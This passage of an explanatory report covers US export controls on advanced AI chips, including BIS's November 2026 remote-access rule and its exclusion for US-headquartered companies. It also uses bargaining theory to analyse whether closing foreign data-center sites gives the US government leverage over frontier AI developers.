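# US export controls on AI chips and where American AI developers can build their data centers

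## What does it mean to move AI computing abroad?

Companies train and run advanced AI models on specialized chips, which they install by the tens or hundreds of thousands in data centers. Since October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, has required a license to ship the most powerful chips to certain countries and buyers, and it has changed both lists several times. The rules target China, but they also affect where American companies can build data centers, because a company that wants one in Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates has to comply with them too.

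Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, have the most at stake. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI (which SpaceX now owns). These companies compete for compute, the processing capacity used to train and run their models.

### What a frontier developer needs

Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public gives an idea of the scale of spending on compute. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, put the company's commitments for future compute and infrastructure at $542 billion to $567 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, used the same filing and put them at roughly $800 billion. The two may differ over which leases to count. In the second quarter of 2026, compute cost Anthropic $5.6 billion, against revenue of $11.6 billion.

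The money goes first to chips, either Nvidia's graphics processors or alternatives such as Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. The chips need electricity and a building that can deliver it and remove the heat. The largest site in *Data Centers*, a directory from the research group Epoch AI, is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Its computing equipment alone draws 1,246 megawatts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The next four sites on the list are also in the United States. Building on this scale is slow. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to one gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) of total power.

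A developer may build abroad because it cannot get enough power at home, or cannot get it soon enough, or because power is cheaper elsewhere. In Narvik, in northern Norway, hydropower costs 4 to 5 cents a unit, compared with up to 10 cents in other parts of Europe, according to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Narvik Norway* (2026).

A site also needs very fast links between its chips, and fiber lines to other sites and to users. Somebody has to pay for all of this years before the revenue arrives. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* describes how developers typically sign a long lease, and banks, insurers and private-credit funds lend against the promised payments, with the chips and the finished buildings as collateral. Lenders will presumably want to know that the chips can legally reach the site. Doubt about whether an export license will be granted could therefore stall a foreign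 project before anyone has applied for one.

### Training and serving

Frontier developers use compute for two main jobs, and the two differ in how freely a company can place them.

Training produces a model by running enormous amounts of data through chips and adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. The chips must continually share their results, and one slow connection can leave thousands of expensive chips idle. Developers therefore train on clusters, large sets of chips linked to work on one job, and prefer to keep each cluster on one campus or on a few campuses connected by dedicated fiber. The campus can be far from customers because nobody is waiting for an answer during training. The main difficulty is finding a site with several hundred megawatts of power or more.

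Serving, or inference, means using a finished model to answer users. Each request occupies a small group of chips for seconds or minutes and is largely independent of the others, so a developer can divide the work among many modest-sized sites. Distance from the user matters only a little, because a signal crosses the Atlantic and back in about a tenth of a second, which is hardly noticeable in an answer that takes several seconds to write. Spare power is often a better reason to serve from abroad than being close to users, as is demand from customers and governments to keep their data in the region.

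A country with a hundred megawatts can therefore host a good deal of serving, while very few countries could house the largest training runs. The division between serving and training is not firm. SpaceX told investors in its prospectus that it was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2 while renting out capacity there and at Colossus to Anthropic (quoted in Willison 2026). Some training is also easier to divide than it used to be, because a growing part of it consists of a model attempting tasks and learning from the results, and the attempts can run at separate sites.

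An export regulator cannot tell from an order for chips whether they will be used to train AI models or to run them. The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore expresses concern about both the training and the running of advanced models in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the "November 2026 rule", which has been in force since November 19.

### Developers, operators and chip sellers

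Frontier developers mostly do not own the machines they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* finds that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Google's and Meta's AI laboratories share their parent companies' enormous chip fleets with the rest of the business. Before SpaceX acquired it, xAI was the only major independent developer that owned most of its compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Epoch AI estimates that Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle control about two-thirds of the world's AI compute.

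Anthropic wants to depend less on cloud companies that also compete with it, and in 2026 it started Anthropic Direct. Even in this program, according to Forlini, partners secure the land, power and buildings and manage the sites, while Anthropic leases what it needs. One such venture, which Macquarie (2026) announced with Anthropic and the Singaporean investor GIC, will look for its first sites mainly in the United States.

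A lease in Norway shows how many companies can be involved in supplying a developer with computing power. In August 2026 the Bitcoin miner Bitdeer leased its hydropowered data center at Tydal, in central Norway, to Volta, a cloud start-up only a few months old. The 16-year lease should bring Bitdeer about $4.7 billion, according to w.media's *Bitdeer signs US$ 4.7 billion lease agreement for AI data center* (2026). It covers 121 megawatts for computing equipment and involves Nvidia chips, with Dell as technology provider.

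Volta in turn sells the compute to an AI developer. Bloomberg identified the customer as Anthropic, and The Decoder's *Anthropic locks in $10 billion of compute from Volta* gives the price as $10 billion over six years, with delivery in two phases through March 2027. Anthropic declined to comment, and Reuters could confirm the agreement but not the customer, according to Forkast. Digi.no's *Gigantkontrakt for KI-datasenter* (2026) reports that the customer is American and plans to sell AI services to Europe. That plan and the size of the site, about a tenth of Colossus 2, suggest that the compute is more for serving models than for training them.

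Volta's lease averages about $290 million a year, and the developer would pay Volta about $1.7 billion a year. The building thus accounts for less than a fifth of the developer's bill, and most of the rest presumably covers the chips and the cost of financing and running them.

In an arrangement like this, the developer may never buy or ship a chip. If the same data center had been in a country to which chip exports require a license, the applicant would probably have been the company sending the hardware (Nvidia, or a server maker such as Dell) or the company that owns or runs the data center. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) advises data centers that own equipment and lease it to customers to settle by contract who will give the exporter the information and commitments it needs for a license.

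The duty can also fall on an operator later, after the chips have arrived. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that whoever holds the chips may need a license if the data center begins to supply large amounts of compute to Chinese companies, even if the holder had no role in the original sale.

A developer that rents can lose a foreign site because the seller's or operator's license application failed. Any condition BIS writes into a license binds the seller or operator first, and affects the developer mainly through their contracts with it.

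### Four kinds of relocation

People who speak of AI companies "relocating" may have any of four things in mind.

A developer can add computing capacity abroad without moving any equipment out of the United States. The developer or a partner builds a data center in another country and fills it with new chips, which usually ship from factories in Asia. The developer's American data centers keep operating as before.

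A developer can also rent foreign capacity that another company has built or is building, which is quicker and easier to undo than building its own. The Narvik campus was first meant for OpenAI, which held talks with the operator, a cloud company called Nscale, but signed nothing. In April 2026 Microsoft agreed to rent the capacity from Nscale instead, as Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026) reports. The line between renting and building is not always clear. Tydal is formally a rental, but Volta would probably not order so many chips without a customer who had already signed.

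A developer that threatens to go abroad is in practice talking about its next data center, not its present ones. The racks in an American data center depend on that building's power and cooling, earn nothing in transit, and lose value as newer chips come out. They also tend to belong to a cloud company, which has other customers for them. Moving them would not avoid the license rules either, because sending a used chip out of the country is an export, just like sending a new one.

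Finally, a company can move its headquarters without moving any chips. This can change how the export rules apply, because they depend on where the recipient is based as well as where the chips go. Under the November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires licenses for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts shipments to companies if they or their ultimate parents are headquartered in the United States and the shipper files certain reports. A frontier developer that moved its head office to London would lose this exemption and find it harder to install chips in Malaysia than it did as an American company. Moving its head office to China would restrict it far more, because BIS requires a license for chips going to Chinese companies wherever they operate.

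Realistic plans to compute abroad are therefore plans to build new capacity there or to rent it.

### What an export license is, and why AI chips need one

An export license is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient, usually for a stated use. BIS grants licenses for AI chips under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which it issues and enforces. The EAR set performance limits for AI hardware in two entries, 3A090 and 4A090, and a chip that exceeds them, or a server containing one, is a controlled AI chip. The rules apply to exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. They also cover chips that have never been in the United States if American technology was used to make them, which includes practically every advanced AI chip. The rules still apply after delivery, and Morgan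 Lewis warns that a company can break them even by using, storing or financing a chip if it knows of a past violation involving that chip.

Companies can export chips that require a license if the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approves their application. BIS may start from a presumption of refusal or judge each application on its merits. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China itself from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review. BIS can also attach conditions to its approval. For those sales to China, exporters must make sure that the recipients screen their own customers. For shipments to the Middle East, the administration promised "rigorous security and reporting requirements."

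The purpose of the controls has stayed fairly constant. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that it wanted to restrict China's ability to obtain technology for modernizing its military. Refusing direct sales is not enough to do that, because there are two ways around the controls. One is diversion, in which a buyer in a third country takes delivery of the chips and passes them on. Members of Congress are asking whether officials mishandled a diversion investigation in Singapore, the Megaspeed case, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). The other is remote access, in which a Chinese company rents chips in a country such as Malaysia and uses them over the internet.

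The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the November 2026 rule, but the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the text, according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.) The rule singles out five countries for their risk of diversion. It also requires a license for chips going to any data center in the world that will supply significant compute to companies from China or other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS said in the announcement that the United States wants the world to adopt American technology. Keeping American developers at home is not among these stated aims, so if the controls do that, it is a side effect.

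Limits on where American AI developers can build abroad could be useful to a US government that wants something from them. It might ask a company to let officials test a model for dangerous capabilities before release, or offer public land, power or finance on condition that the company meets strict security standards. A developer that could build just as well in Norway or the Gulf has some room to refuse, so it may be more willing to accept such conditions when its foreign options narrow. This argument is plausible, but it assumes that those options have narrowed for American companies, and the US-headquartered exclusion is a reason to doubt that. In the five countries where BIS imposed a new license requirement in November 2026, the burden falls mainly on foreign buyers, and a qualifying American developer may be able to build there much as before.

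## When does closing off foreign locations give a government leverage?

Even if export controls close foreign sites to an American developer, the developer may not accept more demands from Washington. That depends on whether it would have built there and what other options it has. Economists and political scientists have studied the same problem in house sales, wage talks and mining investments, and much of what they found applies to data centers.

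### Exit, voice and outside options

A dissatisfied customer or citizen can leave, or stay and complain. Hirschman (1978), in *Exit, Voice, and the State*, called these responses exit and voice, and asked how each affects governments. He traced the idea that exit restrains rulers to the 18th century. Montesquieu praised the bill of exchange, a paper claim that let merchants move wealth abroad unseen, because it made sudden seizures by the crown pointless. Adam Smith observed that owners of capital, unlike landowners, can move their property to another country if taxes become too burdensome.

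Hirschman was less enthusiastic, writing that by the 1970s the rich were using capital flight, or the threat of it, to resist taxes and social reforms. A developer that is free to build abroad could similarly avoid a sensible safety test, though it could also protect itself from an arbitrary government demand.

He thought the threat of capital flight gave owners of capital much less leverage in the largest and most powerful countries, where they feel they have nowhere else to go. He expected them to use voice instead, by trying to influence public opinion and policy, but also to make concessions where reform was plainly necessary. If he was right, closing foreign sites to American developers would make them both comply more and lobby harder, and the lobbying could offset some of the government's gain.

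In bargaining theory, an exit improves a party's deal only if it is better than what the party would get by staying. Muthoo's *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (2000) illustrates this with the sale of a house. Aruna would sell for £50,000 or more, and Mohan would pay up to £70,000. If they are equally impatient, they will probably settle on £60,000. If another buyer then makes Aruna a fixed offer, that offer is her outside option, the best result she can get without Mohan. An offer of £59,000 would not raise the price, because Mohan knows that she would rather take his £60,000. If the offer is £65,000, he has to match it.

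Economists call this the outside option principle: an alternative improves the deal one gets only if it is better than the deal one would have got without it. An older method assumed that the two sides split whatever remains after each has received the value of its alternative. Under that method, even the £59,000 offer would raise Aruna's price, to £64,500. *An Outside Option Experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) tested the two predictions against each other and found that the outside option principle performed well.

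The same reasoning applies to a government that wants to remove alternatives. Losing the £59,000 offer changes nothing for Aruna, while losing the £65,000 offer lowers her price to £60,000, but not to £50,000, where she would barely be willing to sell. Similarly, Washington gains nothing by closing a site that a developer would not have chosen.

### How much leverage does a closed site add?

For data centers, let V_home be the value to a developer of building at home, and V_abroad the value of building at a foreign site. A mandatory condition, which the developer must meet in order to build at home at all, costs it c. Going abroad costs an extra k, for things like new contracts and unfamiliar permits, and the chance of getting an export license is q. The developer accepts the condition if

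V_home − c ≥ q·V_abroad − k

If there are several foreign sites, the right-hand side refers to the best one. The government's leverage is V_home minus the right-hand side, which is the most a condition can cost the developer before it prefers to leave.

Suppose, for illustration, that building at home is worth 100 to a developer, building abroad is worth 95, and moving costs 10. If the developer is certain to get an export license, the foreign site is worth 85 after moving costs, so the developer will accept a condition on building at home that costs it up to 15.

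If the chance of a license falls to 60 percent, the foreign site is worth 0.6 × 95 − 10, or 47. A developer with no other option would then accept a condition costing up to 53. But if a site in a country that needs no license (as in most of Europe) is worth 78 after all costs, the developer would go there rather than accept a condition costing more than 22. The government has cut the value of the best foreign site by 38 but gained only 7 in leverage. To gain more, it would have to close off the second site as well, and then the next best after that.

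Even the increase of 7 may make no difference in practice, because it affects only conditions that cost between 15 and 22. A developer would have accepted a condition costing 10 before the license became uncertain, and it would still refuse one costing 30.

The gap between the best foreign site and the next best probably depends on the workload. Closing off one country should make little difference to serving models to users, since many other countries could host that work, but it might matter much more for the largest training runs.

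The formula also exaggerates the effect of license risk, because it treats a refusal as a total loss. In practice a developer could apply, wait, and come home to accept the condition if the answer is no. If the lost time costs it d, trying abroad first is worth

q·V_abroad − k + (1 − q)(V_home − c − d)

If the chance of a license is 60 percent, d is 10 and no other country is available, the limit is about 28, not 53. An uncertain license is a much weaker deterrent for a company that can apply and wait for the decision.

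Slow licensing can hurt a developer even if BIS eventually approves the license. Each month of waiting lowers V_abroad, because new chips make older ones less valuable and a competitor may release a better AI model. In Muthoo's account of bargaining, the more patient side gets the better deal. He adds that when neither side has a good outside option, the result depends more on how well each does during the dispute. Google has its own chips, so it could probably withstand a long dispute over its next data center more easily than Anthropic, which mostly rents chips.

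### Conditions on government support

Governments also offer help, such as public land or cheap loans, with conditions attached. A developer can decline this help and still build at home, but it cannot build at home without complying with a mandate. If it declines the help, it can choose the better of an unsupported American data center and the best foreign site.

| Building at home without support | Best foreign site | Most the developer will accept in conditions |
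|---|---|---|
| 100 | 85 | 10 |
| 100 | none open | 10 |
| 70 | 85 | 25 |
| 70 | 78 | 32 |
| 70 | none open | 40 |

A developer that can build at home for 100 without government support will accept conditions that cost it at most 10, whatever its options abroad. Export controls add to the government's leverage only when building at home without support is so unattractive that the developer would otherwise build abroad.

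Closing off foreign locations could give the federal government leverage if power is scarce or towns refuse to host data centers. Daly and Cooper (2026), in *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*, describe communities across the United States turning against data centers. They also report that the Senate passed a bill on November 19 to speed up permits for power plants and transmission lines. If the House agrees and the law works, developers will find it easier to build without special help, and the government will have less to offer them in exchange for accepting conditions.

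The effect is the opposite for mandates, which apply to every site in the country. Anything that makes the United States a better place to build increases the mandate cost a developer will accept before moving abroad. If building at home became worth 110 without any support, a developer with a foreign site worth 85 would accept a mandate costing up to 25, instead of 15. Cheap power at home may therefore increase the government's leverage as much as a license requirement abroad.

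### After the money is spent

A developer's bargaining position weakens once it has built a data center. Raymond Vernon described this shift for multinational companies in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), calling it the "obsolescing bargain". According to *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004), this became the best-known account of how such companies deal with host governments. At first the company has more bargaining power because it can still invest elsewhere. Once it has put its money into a site, power shifts to the host government, which can use those assets as leverage.

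A foreign government that is trying to attract a developer today could therefore demand more once the data center is built. A careful developer will account for this risk before building, which lowers V_abroad even where export licensing is not an obstacle.

The US government already has leverage over American AI developers because most of the sites they could lose are in the United States. The five largest sites in Epoch AI's directory are all there, and export controls have little to do with this leverage. A developer that dislikes a new condition on an existing site has to weigh it against the cost of giving up the site, which is normally far higher than the cost of building the next one somewhere else.

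Data centers may not follow Vernon's pattern. Kobrin's *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries* (1987) examined 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 developing countries. Bargaining power explained how the companies and governments dealt with each other. There was strong evidence that companies in extractive industries, such as mining, lost power over time, but Kobrin did not find this to be inherent to manufacturing.

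One plausible reason is that a factory keeps needing its parent company's technology, whereas a mine mostly needs the ore. A data center's building and grid connection cannot move, as with a mine, but its chips need replacing every few years, so it also keeps needing outside technology. Its owner usually hopes to expand as well, and a government that demands more from the owner once a site is finished may lose the next investment.

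Renting shifts some of the risk from the AI developer to the data center's owner. At Tydal in Norway, Bitdeer owns the building and has leased it out on a 16-year lease, while the AI developer has reportedly committed to six years. If Norway imposed heavy new costs, the developer could leave after those six years, long before the landlord could recover its money, though it would presumably have to honor its contract until then.

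### Would the government carry out its threat?

In the formula, the developer either accepts the condition or leaves. The formula doesn't include how the government would respond if the developer simply refused. The developer will know that a government that badly wants data centers at home may not be willing to lose one.

Muthoo illustrates the point with a corrupt policeman who catches a thief with a stolen million dollars. The policeman would get nothing for reporting the theft, so his threat to report it is empty and they split the money, however severe the penalty for theft. Daly and Cooper report that President Trump said of data centers in November 2026, "We want them to build it here." An administration with that aim would find it hard to turn a developer away, so the 22 in the example is a ceiling, and the condition actually negotiated could cost much less.

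Officials also have to guess where the ceiling is. A developer knows roughly how much a site in Norway is worth to it, but has an incentive to exaggerate that value. If officials believe the exaggeration, they will ask for too little. If they disbelieve an accurate figure, they may impose a condition that costs the company 20 when its real limit is 15, and lose the data center.

The US government also does not always act in a coordinated way. On November 20, 2026, a day after the November 2026 rule took effect with its exemption for American companies, Trump threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centers abroad. According to *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026), he had not yet told his own officials. He did not specify how the tax would work, whom it would affect or when it might start. He also said that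 his administration would block a proposed data center in Finland.

A tax on building abroad would make every foreign site worse at once, which a license requirement for a few countries cannot do. In the first example, a tax of 20 would cut the value of the best foreign site from 85 to 65 and that of the license-free one from 78 to 58, raising the limit from 15 to 35. It is unclear whether the tax would affect a developer that only rents from a foreign operator. The threat of a tax is also a weak commitment. In Muthoo's account, a public stand strengthens a negotiator only if backing down would harm him, and a president who has not told his staff about a plan can drop it with little harm to himself.

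### Lobbying and lawsuits

A developer that cannot build abroad can still oppose government policy at home, much as Hirschman expected. Constantin (2026), in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation, now it wants the rules*, relays a Politico report that AI executives who had backed Trump's deregulation now call his improvised crackdown worse than anything Biden proposed.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, filed a court brief against the Pentagon's actions toward Anthropic. The group's *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory* (Noble and McSherry, 2026) calls the administration's approach to AI safety haphazard at best and unconstitutional at worst.

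A lawsuit is in effect another outside option, and it doesn't depend on foreign sites. Suppose that suing imposes a burden of 3 units on a developer, in fees and official ill will, and has a 30 percent chance of overturning a condition. If the developer loses, it complies. Suing is then worthwhile whenever the condition's burden is more than 10 units, because 30 percent of that burden is more than 3. Closing every foreign site would not change that threshold, although a government with a strong legal case could raise it.

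Some conditions meet no resistance because developers want them. In October 2026, Anthropic urged California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to let the state seek court orders against dangerous AI models (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky*). A company may welcome a rule that it already meets, or one that also binds its competitors. For such a company, c is close to zero or negative, so the government needs no leverage over it. The request also shows that a developer can face more than one government at home, since a state may impose conditions that the federal government did not ask for.

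### What happened when an AI company threatened to leave?

In May 2023, while the European Union was drafting its AI Act, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company would try to comply but could "cease operating" there if it was unable to (Perrigo, 2023, *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Altman Warns*). He told Reuters that the current draft would be "over-regulating" and that he had heard it would be "pulled back".

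The threat lasted two days. Thierry Breton, the EU's industry chief, criticized it (BusinessLIVE, 2023). Kim van Sparrentak, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the law, said lawmakers would not let American companies blackmail them. That Friday, Altman wrote that OpenAI was excited to keep operating in Europe and "of course" had no plans to leave (DW, *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation*). The EU adopted the AI Act the following year.

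The Decoder (2023) argued that OpenAI had never planned to give up a market of more than 500 million customers to Google. In Muthoo's terms, Altman's outside option of withdrawing from Europe was too poor to matter, so European lawmakers could safely ignore it.

However, Altman was threatening to stop selling, not to build a data center elsewhere. A company that builds its next cluster abroad can still serve a country's customers over the internet, but it loses them if it quits the market. The episode is therefore weak evidence about whether a developer could credibly threaten to build abroad. It also suggests that a government could avoid the problem by attaching its conditions to selling AI models in the country rather than to the data centers, because a large market is much harder to replace than a building site.

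By 2026, the Austrian government wanted to attract leading AI companies to the EU after US measures had disrupted Anthropic's business, according to *You Can't Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty* (Toma, 2026). Toma grants that Europe's legal stability has become an attraction but doubts that regulation can replace American compute. Steadier law would make a European site more valuable to a developer only if Europe could also supply enough power and chips.

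## Where do American companies need a license to install AI chips?

As of December 2026, an American company can install AI chips in Norway, Japan or India without an export license. It can also do so in Malaysia if the shipper files reports, but a Malaysian company would need a license for the same chips. In Saudi Arabia, both companies would need a license. The requirements depend on how powerful the chip is, which country it is going to, who will receive it and who will use it.

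### How powerful is the chip?

BIS rates a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which combines the number of calculations the chip can do each second with the length of the numbers in them. Entry 3A090 of the EAR gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, and these operations make up most of the arithmetic in an AI model. The formula doubles the rate because chipmakers count the multiplication and the addition separately on their data sheets. The formula's result is therefore the speed on the data sheet multiplied by the bit length, which is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies.

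Nvidia's H100 does about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. On 16-bit numbers it runs at half the speed, so its TPP is the same. If a chip's TPP varies with bit length, the highest value counts. Some data sheets list a doubled speed that the chip reaches only by skipping zeros, but that speed doesn't count under the EAR.

Paragraph 3A090.a, the main limit, covers chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. It also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their performance density (TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimeters) is 5.92 or more. Without the density test, a buyer could get around the limit by linking many small chips instead of a few large ones. Paragraph 3A090.b covers a band of weaker data center chips.

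These limits date from 2023. One commenter had complained that only a small group of specialists could understand the 2022 version. The Bureau of Industry and Security disagreed but simplified the calculation.

The makers' published speeds put the chips in frontier developers' data centers far above the limit. The last column shows how many chips add up to 12,000,000 TPP, a threshold that matters for data centers with Chinese customers.

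| Chip | Peak speed, in trillions of operations per second | TPP | Chips per 12,000,000 TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 312 (16-bit) | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 (8-bit) | 15,832 | 758 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 2,520 (8-bit) | 20,160 | 595 |
| Google Ironwood | 4,614 (8-bit) | 36,912 | 325 |
| Nvidia B300 | 15,000 (4-bit) | 60,000 | 200 |

Even Nvidia's A100, introduced in 2020, is slightly above 4,800. A developer could not realistically avoid the controls by using weaker chips, because it would need thousands more of them and would fall behind its competitors.

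### How American rules reach chips from Taiwan

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most advanced AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security applies US export controls to these chips through the foreign direct product rule, in section 734.9(h) of the EAR.

The rule applies to items that meet both a product test and a destination test. To meet the product test, an item must be in one of the controlled entries, such as 3A090 or 4A090. It must also be the "direct product" of certain American technology or software, or come from a plant that is itself the product of such technology or has a major component that is. TSMC's factories depend on American manufacturing equipment, so its AI chips meet this test. Since January 2025, any location in the world has met the destination test.

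Neither part depends on who designed the chip or whether anyone is selling it, so Google's and Amazon's own chips fall under the EAR just as Nvidia's do. If Google sent its own chips from Taiwan to its data center in Saudi Arabia, that would be a reexport and Google would need a license. A developer that designs its own chips is less dependent on Nvidia but has no more freedom over where to put them.

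Foundries and packaging companies also have to check what they are making. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires them to presume that certain advanced chips they export exceed the 3A090.a limit and are meant for data centers. The November 2026 rule gives chip designers in countries that need a license fewer ways to overcome that presumption. This makes little difference to American frontier developers, whose chips exceed the limit anyway.

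A chip can come under the EAR without needing a license. For example, a chip in Norway comes under the EAR, although nobody needed a license to send it there. BIS can still require one if the owner later wants to move the chip to Saudi Arabia or transfer it to a Chinese company in Norway.

### Which countries need a license?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sorts countries into lettered groups, which it lists in *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*. Group A consists mostly of countries that belong to international export control arrangements. Its subgroup A:5 holds close partners, including most of Western Europe, Japan, South Korea and Australia, while A:6 is smaller and its members get somewhat less favorable treatment. Group D holds countries that concern BIS for particular reasons. Countries are in D:1 for national security, D:4 for missile technology and D:5 because the United States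 has an arms embargo on them. A country can be in several groups at once.

The first controls, in October 2022, covered shipments to China. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the license requirement to every country in country groups D:1, D:4 or D:5 that was not also in A:5 or A:6. Shipments to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, both then in D:4, now needed licenses, as did shipments to Vietnam, which is in D:1.

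The 2023 rule also required a license if the buyer or its ultimate parent was headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, wherever the buyer operated.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 extended the license requirement to the whole world. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but the worldwide requirement remained in the text of the EAR for the next year and a half. In practice, BIS went back to requiring licenses for the countries covered by its 2023 rules, though Morrison Foerster describes a lack of clarity about which parts of the AI Diffusion Rule still applied.

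On May 31, 2026, BIS issued guidance that the older restriction on Chinese-owned companies was still in force. Some exporters had apparently wondered whether it had lapsed too. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the restriction, which covers companies from D:5 countries and Macau, was older than the AI Diffusion Rule, so a promise not to enforce the newer rule did not affect it. BIS added that, at least until further notice, the guidance did not require legitimate data center operators to stop using chips they already had.

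The November 2026 rule made the text match practice again. It removed the worldwide requirement, restored the requirement for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil by name. None of these five is in group D, and Singapore is even in A:6. A country's group therefore no longer fully determines whether chips need a license there.

The license requirement still doesn't apply in most places where an American developer might want to build. No member of the European Union is in group D, and neither are Britain, Norway, Switzerland, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Australia or India.

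The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can quickly change where a license is required. The Commerce Secretary may add any country to the five after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS also warned that countries that tolerate evasion of the rule could face import restrictions, a license requirement for chips or a move to a more restricted country group. Since a large data center takes years to build, chips that need no license when the developer signs a lease may need one by the time they are ready. For deals already under way, the November 2026 rule offered only a conditional 30-day grace period for qualifying shipments already en route.

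### The exclusion for American companies

For the five added countries, the exclusion for US-headquartered companies covers any company whose ultimate parent is American. Microsoft's Malaysian subsidiary would therefore qualify, but a joint venture majority-owned by a Malaysian partner probably would not.

The exclusion applies only if the exporter, or whoever reexports the chips or transfers them within the country, files reports. Without those reports the shipment needs a license, so a careful developer will require reporting in its purchase contract. A developer that ships its own chips, as Google does, would have to file the reports itself.

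Under the November 2026 rule, then, a qualifying company files reports instead of applying for a license that BIS could refuse. The reports could still help the US government, because they would give BIS a record of the chips that American companies install in those countries. That record would make it easier to notice missing chips or design a stricter rule later.

The exclusion does not extend to group D, so an American company needs a license to send controlled AI chips to Saudi Arabia, Qatar or Vietnam, just as a foreign company does. Oddly, this means American companies can build more easily in the five countries BIS singled out in November for an unacceptable risk of diversion than in Saudi Arabia. This is probably because BIS was worried about foreign buyers in those five countries, whereas the 2023 requirement covered whole countries and did not distinguish American buyers from others.

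An American company cannot use the exclusion to supply others either. If it installed chips in Malaysia and then sold them to a Malaysian company, the sale would be a transfer within the country, which the EAR define as a change in the end use or end user of an item. The Malaysian buyer does not qualify for the exclusion, so the transfer would need a license.

### Does the exclusion cover chips that an American developer rents?

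Frontier developers mostly rent their compute, so it matters whose headquarters count. Morrison Foerster says the exclusion covers American "ultimate consignees or end users". The EAR define the ultimate consignee as the main party abroad that receives the item, and the end user as the person abroad that receives and ultimately uses it.

The exclusion should apply if an American developer buys chips and rents only floor space, power and cooling from a Malaysian landlord, because the developer or its local subsidiary receives and uses the chips. It should also apply if the developer rents compute from an American cloud company such as Microsoft or Oracle, because that company takes delivery of the chips.

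The difficult case is a developer that rents chips from a foreign-owned operator. The operator receives the chips and keeps them in its building, while the developer only uses them over the internet, so the developer does not fit the definition of an end user well. BIS's long-standing view of cloud computing also counts against treating the developer as the end user. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in 2009 and confirmed in 2014 that providing computing capacity over a network is not an export. On that view, the operator receives the chips and the developer only buys a service.

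However, an American end user might be enough without an American consignee, since Morrison Foerster's wording joins the two with "or". A developer that takes over a whole cluster for six years is arguably the end user, because no other company uses the cluster. For the UAE, by contrast, BIS exempts a shipment only if all the ultimate consignees and end users are approved, according to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status*. If a foreign tenant later replaced the American one in Malaysia, the change of user could count as a transfer, and BIS could then require a license.

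The narrower reading is most likely correct, so the exclusion would not cover ordinary renting from a foreign-owned operator, and the operator would need a license before the chips could ship. BIS added the five countries because it feared that buyers there would pass chips on, and a foreign owner can do that whoever its tenant is. The wording is still unclear enough that such an operator would want a written answer from BIS before ordering. BIS is taking comments on the rule until January 19, 2027, and could clarify the exclusion when it revises the text.

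The gap matters little for developers that rent from Microsoft, Amazon, Google or Oracle. It matters more for deals with newer foreign cloud companies. Britain's Nscale, for example, could supply an American customer from Norway without a license but would probably need one from Malaysia. A developer could avoid this by buying the chips itself and paying the foreign company to run them, but it would then have to finance the most expensive part of the data center.

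### Data centers with Chinese customers

The November 2026 rule contains a separate control that applies in every country, including those where chips otherwise need no license. It covers remote access to chips, which had been uncontrolled under BIS's view of cloud computing.

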